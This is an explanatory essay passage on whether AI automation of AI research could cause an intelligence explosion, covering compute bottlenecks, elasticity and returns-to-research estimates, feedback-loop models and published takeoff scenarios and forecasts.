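The same mathematics can give a higher limit than Amdahl's law, whose limit of five assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability* assumes that more of one task can partly make up for less of another, as when a team runs many more experiments with less thought about each. If the elasticity between equally weighted tasks is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 80% of them raises output fivefold before researchers spend any more time on the rest. Once researchers move all their time to the remaining 20%, the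 total gain is 25-fold. But the paper leaves experiment compute out of its model, so a shortage of chips could prevent either gain.

### Two estimates that contradict each other

Finding the real elasticity requires looking at what companies have done. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour.

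The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so each 1% fall in the relative price of compute was associated with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a large increase in AI labour could speed up research without new chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They did this because models grew enormously over the decade, and if an idea has to be tested at close to full size, each test grew as well. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

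The same spending history can suggest that compute can replace research labour or that it can't, depending on what compute means. In a made-up example, a company's wages double over ten years while the price of a calculation falls by nine tenths. Its largest training run becomes a thousand times bigger, so one experiment at that size costs a hundred times as much as before. The share of its research budget spent on compute rises. If compute means calculations, the company replaced labour with something that had become cheaper. If compute means experiments at the largest scale, the company spent a growing share of its budget on them even as they became far more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't use labour instead.

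The gap between the two estimates comes from different assumptions about what researchers need from chips, not from random error. Even using the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, 2.58 is more than two standard errors above 1, and −0.10 is more than two below it.

Whitfill and Wu see something in favour of each version. The one that counts calculations has better data. But if it were right, the estimate shouldn't have changed when they allowed for the size of training runs, and it changed completely.

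Both estimates rely on poor data, with 27 observations from four companies. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, because the estimates depend only on changes, but both could be wrong if it changed.

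The constant ratio is a particular problem for the frontier version, because it means the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. OpenAI's staff grew many times over in the same years. If labour were useless without more experiments, most of those hires would have added nothing to research. That is hard to believe, but many of them worked on products, and the headcounts don't separate product staff from researchers.

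Developers learn a lot from small experiments, so AI progress can't depend only on full-size tests. But they also spend heavily on larger experiments, which they wouldn't do if small ones were enough.

### Getting more from the same chips

People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers would need less compute for each discovery, for example by running smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, a company that can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. They treat this ability as fixed, so it has no effect on their estimate. If AI systems became better than people at extrapolating from small runs, the number of useful experiments would rise without any new chips.

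The reply is plausible for changes whose effects follow a smooth trend as models grow. It is weaker for abilities that small models lack, because researchers can't learn whether a change helps from a small model that scores zero both with and without it.

AI systems could also save compute by choosing experiments better. If a team can tell which of its ideas are best, it can test twenty of those instead of a hundred mediocre ones and make the same discoveries with a fifth of the compute. AI systems could also look for bugs before a run starts, or stop a failing run after an hour. These savings are limited because some results can't be predicted without running the experiment. They also depend on research judgement, which is the skill agents have so far shown least.

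The reply with the best evidence is that AI can make code more efficient. therandomarchivist reports that in OpenAI's NanoGPT test, GPT-6.2 Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by 42.87% on average, compared with 14.59% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A 42.87% saving would let a team run 1.75 times as many experiments on the same chips. The saving on a developer's own code would be much smaller, because that code has already had years of tuning.

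Whitfill and Wu raise a subtler problem with relying on efficiency. A better algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the final training run more effective by the same proportion. If the company uses the improvement to build a more capable model, and then has to scale up its experiments to match, it can run no more of them than before. Efficiency therefore eases the bottleneck only if experiments don't have to keep pace with frontier models.

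AI agents that do research use chips that experiments also need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for running AI researchers, running their experiments, and training the next model, and treats a shortage of any of the three as a possible bottleneck. If the number of chips is fixed, adding another agent will at some point slow research, because the experiments it displaces would have contributed more than its ideas do.

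The most direct evidence on whether these constraints limit progress comes from inside Anthropic. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the details, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so METR's finding doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

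### What the pace of progress shows so far

If automation already had a large effect across the industry, the best models should be improving faster than before. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the difference is too small to be strong evidence of a speedup.

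Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index's top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Agents could do very little research then, so something else must have nearly doubled the pace. Any later doubling could also have causes other than automated research.

Anthropic's models show a clearer acceleration. Using Anthropic's version of the index, METR found that their scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

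The estimate for Anthropic has also risen gradually as newer models were added to the data. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Thezvi points out that the data from public models alone could still be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the trend.

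AI assistance may not explain that jump. forecastingaifutures reports in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance, but gave no details. Todd, writing from outside the company, argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

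METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. That leaves better algorithms, better data, or more effort of some kind, and AI could have supplied all of these by October 2026. METR had not expected a marked acceleration. Its report, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to compensate.

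Algorithmic efficiency would be a more direct measure than benchmark scores, since it tracks what research adds when compute is held constant, but the public figures are of little help. The two- to sixfold yearly gain that Bengio and colleagues cite predates most of the agents' work, and the range is so wide that a company could double its pace, from twofold to fourfold a year, and still be within it. METR examined Anthropic's own records of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted the estimates.

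Company leaders have been less cautious. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen across the industry", and he urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL reported. In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected more acceleration over the next year.

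The writer and technologist Ramez Naam read the companies' charts differently. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he concluded that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Brin was describing how Google uses its models, while Naam was looking at what OpenAI's models can do. Only Pichai commented on pace, and he gave no figure. A company can also release models more often without making each one a bigger advance. Naam wrote before METR's report and GPT-6.2 Astra, so his reading may be out of date for OpenAI. Still, his scepticism fits the industry-wide index better than the executives' language does.

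Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up, partly because of AI. The evidence that the whole industry has sped up is much weaker. None of the evidence properly tests the third premise, because every frontier developer has been adding computing power and agents at the same time. A company that doubled its agents and kept its chips fixed for six months would provide better evidence than any of the indices.

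### If only some of the premises hold

If AI systems never learn to choose questions and judge results, but there is enough compute, the number of people with good judgement will limit how much research speeds up. That limit could still be high. At five times the old pace, for example, a company would make a year's progress in about ten weeks. It could go faster still by hiring more people with good judgement, so the companies that employ them would have a lasting advantage.

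If AI can do all the work but compute is the bottleneck, the pace of progress depends on the supply of chips. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit of each input, doubling compute raises output by a third, but with unlimited labour it would double output. Automation would therefore make each chip more valuable for research, and companies would shift spending from salaries to hardware. Governments could influence the pace more through policy on chips than through rules about agents.

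AI could speed up progress even if it falls well short of doing most research tasks, provided it helps a great deal with the ones it can do. Anthropic seems to be in roughly this position. The gain would last only as long as the models kept taking on more of the work, because speeding up the same tasks again would help less each time.

If all three premises hold, AI progress is faster than it would be without automation, but it won't necessarily keep accelerating. That depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to find.

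## When faster research would become a takeoff

If automation doubled a company's pace of research only once, the company would build each new model in half the time, but progress would not keep speeding up. A takeoff requires either a far larger jump or a feedback loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Diminishing returns weaken such a loop, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

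### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But people rarely say exactly what counts as a takeoff, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about how long it took.

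Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Anyone could apply this test afterward. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be an enormous change.

It could also feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple economy in which AI can replace people in any job and AI output triples every year. If people's output stays at 100, the last few years look like this:

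| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and it would fully double if people's own output grew a little. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, although annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years.

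However, world output is a poor early warning. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies but has little visible effect until the resulting systems start operating outside them. For that reason, some forecasters measure AI progress directly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how many years of progress at the recent rate could happen in a single year.

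### A single jump or a feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish the jump in speed when a company automates its research from what happens to the pace afterward. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the jump partly with a simple economic model, in which the number of chips is fixed and the pace of research grows with the square root of labour. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by √30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 copies multiplies the pace by only another 2.8, because copies working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Together, these make research about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of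 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy gains.

They assume that AI software, which includes everything that improves AI except more computing power, has recently doubled in quality every three months. At eight times that pace, it would double every 11 days. If it kept doubling every 11 days, the speed-up would be a very large one-time jump. With a feedback loop, the next doubling might take 10 days, then 9. If diminishing returns outweighed the feedback, the next doubling might take 12 days, then 13.

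### The condition for a software explosion

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not need any new chips. The condition for one follows from a simple model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a company gets out of each chip, and let *I* be all the research that people and AI systems have done so far. Suppose that

*A = I^r*

The exponent *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient.

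Once AI systems do all the research, twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to *A*. To double *A*, the company has to multiply *I* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but the company has twice the effort available. Dividing by two gives the time it needs:

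*time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^((1 − r)/r)*

The factor is about 0.87 if *r* is 1.25, exactly 1 if *r* is 1, and about 1.19 if *r* is 0.8. Starting with a doubling that takes 100 days, these small differences add up:

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second doubling | 87 days | 100 days | 119 days |
| Fifth doubling | 57 days | 100 days | 200 days |
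| Tenth doubling | 29 days | 100 days | 476 days |
| Total for ten doublings | 579 days | 1,000 days | 2,461 days |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. With *r* at 1.25, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 773 days. No real system can do that, so the model must stop applying at some point.

A value of *r* below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration, but software could still improve very quickly for a year. If software doubled every 11 days at first and *r* were 0.8, it would double about 11 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace. The company would make nearly three years' worth of software progress in that year, even though the pace would slow throughout.

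### What the simple model leaves out

The formula makes the pace change too quickly because it assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research per day. Davidson and Houlden account for duplicated work and a fixed supply of experiment compute by multiplying the exponent by a number *p*, which is 0.3 under their median assumptions. If *r* is 1.25, each doubling then takes 0.96 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times. Progress still accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, but more gradually.

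Their version still assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, which means labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute. If the elasticity is close to zero, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, the feedback would weaken sharply as AI labour grew.

The simple model also sets no limit on how much software can improve. Davidson and Houlden add one by lowering *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and software can double 40 more times. Each doubling then lowers *r* by 0.03, so progress starts to slow after about seven doublings, when software is roughly a hundred times better.

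Nobody knows how efficient AI software can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns over a lifetime with about a ten-thousandth of the computation they assume for training an AI system that can automate research. Even people are probably not the most efficient learners possible, since they can't study for thousands of years and spend much of their time on other things. Davidson and Houlden therefore leave room for software to become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient, though they acknowledge that this range involves a lot of guesswork.

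New models also take time to train. If a training run lasts three months, the company can't release a model with a new set of discoveries every 11 days. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that training runs and experiments could keep getting shorter, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a training run can't also use it to train a more capable model.

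Finally, the model doesn't include people, who might stop the work to understand a result, check that an AI system is safe or consult a lawyer. An estimate of *r* therefore describes what might be technically possible, not what a company would choose or a government would allow.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives their estimates as about 1.4 for training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits) and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. The values fall on both sides of 1, and none is for language models.

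Davidson and Houlden start with the figure for image recognition because it has the best data, then adjust it for the conditions of a software explosion:

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| None (efficiency of training image-recognition models) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
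| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, on which easy discoveries are waiting | 1.7 |
| Discoveries become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their median is therefore 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limits on experiments.

Several of the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. For example, Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate to account for more capable models. They based the doubling on small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and made the other adjustments in the same proportions, *r* would have been almost exactly 1.

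Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the first jump at about 60%. That figure follows from their range for *r*. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, it exceeds 1 about 58% of the time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance at about 50%. Both figures are estimates, and based on the history, *r* could easily be above or below 1.

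Davidson and Houlden combine *r* with the first jump and the distance to the ceiling to estimate a 60% chance that software improvements would fit at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they would fit at least ten. They attribute half of recent progress to extra compute, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

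### Explosions that need chips or factories

Davidson and colleagues describe two other feedback loops. AI systems could design better chips, which would run more AI systems to design the next ones. AI systems and robots could also build more chip factories, and more robots. The three kinds of intelligence explosion they consider depend on which loops are needed:

| Kind of explosion | What AI systems improve | Estimated chance that progress accelerates |
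|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 50% |
| AI technology | Software and chip designs | 75% |
| Full stack | Software, chip designs and chip production | 90% |

The chances rise because the returns from the loops add together. If *r* were 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chip design, neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they would, because the total of 1.2 is above 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate that *r* for chip design has been about 6, based on how much chips have improved as research on them has grown. They think it might fall to about 4 as easy discoveries run out. Some experts think current chip technology is close to fundamental limits, which would lower *r* further, but Davidson and colleagues still expect *r* to be comfortably above 1.

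The argument is simpler for production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output grows at least as fast as inputs. If the robots also help improve their own design, output grows faster than inputs. Scarce raw materials would slow this growth, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

Human population growth shows how such a loop can speed up and then end. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more food and more ideas for producing it. Davidson and colleagues expect any accelerating growth to level off eventually, forming an S-shaped curve.

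The percentages come from a rough research note and ignore regulation and other human constraints. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because adding a working feedback loop can only make acceleration more likely. But the explosions most likely to accelerate would also be slower, since building factories takes years, and easier for outsiders to notice. A full-stack explosion would need new factories and many robots, while a software explosion could take place in existing data centres.

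### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do part of the work. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

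METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled doesn't answer that question, because Anthropic kept adding chips.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the following condition:

*returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1*

They put the returns to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that a company needs algorithms about 15% more efficient to raise its score by one point without extra compute. The feedback sustains itself if that one-point gain then makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback to sustain itself.

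To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out when coding agents were new. They assume that AI gave researchers no benefit when Anthropic released the older model and made them four times as productive by the time of the newer one, as Anthropic's staff poll suggested. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

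The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still grew threefold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to roughly 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI only doubled research productivity over those 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point, too small under either assumption.

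An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 19%, enough to meet the condition. The calculation is decent evidence that the feedback was too weak over the period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

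There is also a financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which help build better models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation but consider it obvious that it already operates at AI companies. AI progress could therefore keep accelerating for a while even if the software loop alone is too weak, as long as customers and investors keep paying and manufacturers can supply the chips.

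### Where each strand enters the models

Research agents add to research effort, but their contribution is the hardest part of the condition to measure because it depends on how much useful research a more capable model does, not how many hours it runs. The agents in the shadow evaluations would have added very little, since the reviewers rejected both papers.

Automated algorithm discovery directly raises efficiency. When AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, it raised *A* by about 1%. But a search with an automatic scorer improves only the parts that a program can score, and Cunningham and colleagues show why that may cause a "growth spurt" instead of a lasting acceleration. Once those parts need little compute, the others account for most of the compute used. A part can also have little room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical power can get at most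 twice as fast.

When engineers use algorithm discovery to improve chips, it also becomes part of the chip-design loop. This may matter more than its effect on software if Davidson and colleagues are right that the returns to chip design are much higher.

Theorem proving could contribute to a takeoff mainly by improving models' capabilities, if training on formal proofs makes them better at research. It is still uncertain how far skill at proofs carries over to other research.

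All three strands do best where answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress will accelerate first in such areas, including mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms, and be much slower in messier work. AI systems might then become far better at improving their own algorithms while world output barely changed, which would not be a takeoff by Christiano's test.

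Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how well skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. The disagreement is partly about how much data future systems will need to learn an unfamiliar job, and partly about how much greater intelligence can speed up trial and error. A chemist or a factory manager often has to wait for the result of one attempt before planning the next, and more intelligence may not shorten the wait much. If the need for data and the slowness of trial and error are both serious obstacles, large effects elsewhere would lag behind automated research inside AI companies, which would give governments some time to respond.

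### Scenarios and forecasts

The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, predicts one of the fastest takeoffs of any detailed forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long people would need to build superhuman AI without AI help, then how much AI would speed up the work. Their median estimate was eight months from an AI system that matches the best human programmers to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another five months to superintelligence in every intellectual field. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate this to ten years of AI progress in 13 months, and put the chance of an even faster intelligence explosion at about 20%.

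Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026. In the first, progress stalls because good research judgement doesn't come from more compute and data, or because chips or electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since none of the abilities it can measure have levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks current trends lead here. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and progress depends on the supply of compute and on how quickly those systems find better ways to use it.

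Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good judgement, because each researcher would direct far more work. That claim is too strong, because by Amdahl's law any fixed share of human work limits the speed-up. The gain could be very large, but it would happen only once unless the human share kept shrinking or the company kept adding chips.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily lead to a takeoff, because its successor might be only slightly better and the next one might take longer to build.

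Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, are much more sceptical of a takeoff. Toner and colleagues adapted two scenarios of automation from Kapoor. In one, based on Amdahl's law, AI takes over coding and experiments but not tasks such as inventing whole research programmes, so people stay closely involved and the pace remains manageable. In the other, the "expanding pie", people keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research might move very fast, but people would remain central to it.

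The formula for *r* assumes that AI systems can do all the work that research will ever need, so it doesn't cover the expanding pie. Past automation offers some support for Kapoor's picture. When compilers took over translating code, programmers moved on to larger programs. But a sufficiently general AI system might learn each new kind of work as quickly as people could, and then there would be no reason for people to keep a share of the work.

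### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues contrast these scenarios with two in which AI steadily takes over the whole research process. In the "explosion" version, productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, and no bottleneck lasts long. In the "fizzle" version, discoveries become so hard to find that capabilities level off despite the automation. The early years could look much the same in all four, with AI doing more each month and researchers getting more done.

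The CSET workshop found that people expecting fast progress and people expecting slow progress could both explain away evidence against their view. For example, AI models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed them.

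The two sides also interpret evidence of fast progress differently. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, one side expects the gains to speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. The other side replies that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner. An obstacle that hasn't appeared yet may not exist, or it may not have started to matter.

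METR's report on Anthropic, published after the workshop, is open to both readings. A twofold acceleration, mostly due to AI, is what the early stage of an explosion might look like. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which sceptics already expected AI to do well.

Some evidence would be harder to explain away because the pictures predict different results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more experiment compute, then compare the results. This would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If companies also published how much compute they use to train their models and to run AI researchers, outsiders could better estimate *r* and how strongly better models feed back into research.

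Toner and colleagues suggest watching what human researchers do as AI takes over their old tasks. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work that AI can't do, that would support the expanding pie. If the new work runs out and progress continues without them, it would be much harder to argue that people are essential. This evidence might come late, though. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be few signs of progress on the most demanding research tasks until shortly before full automation.
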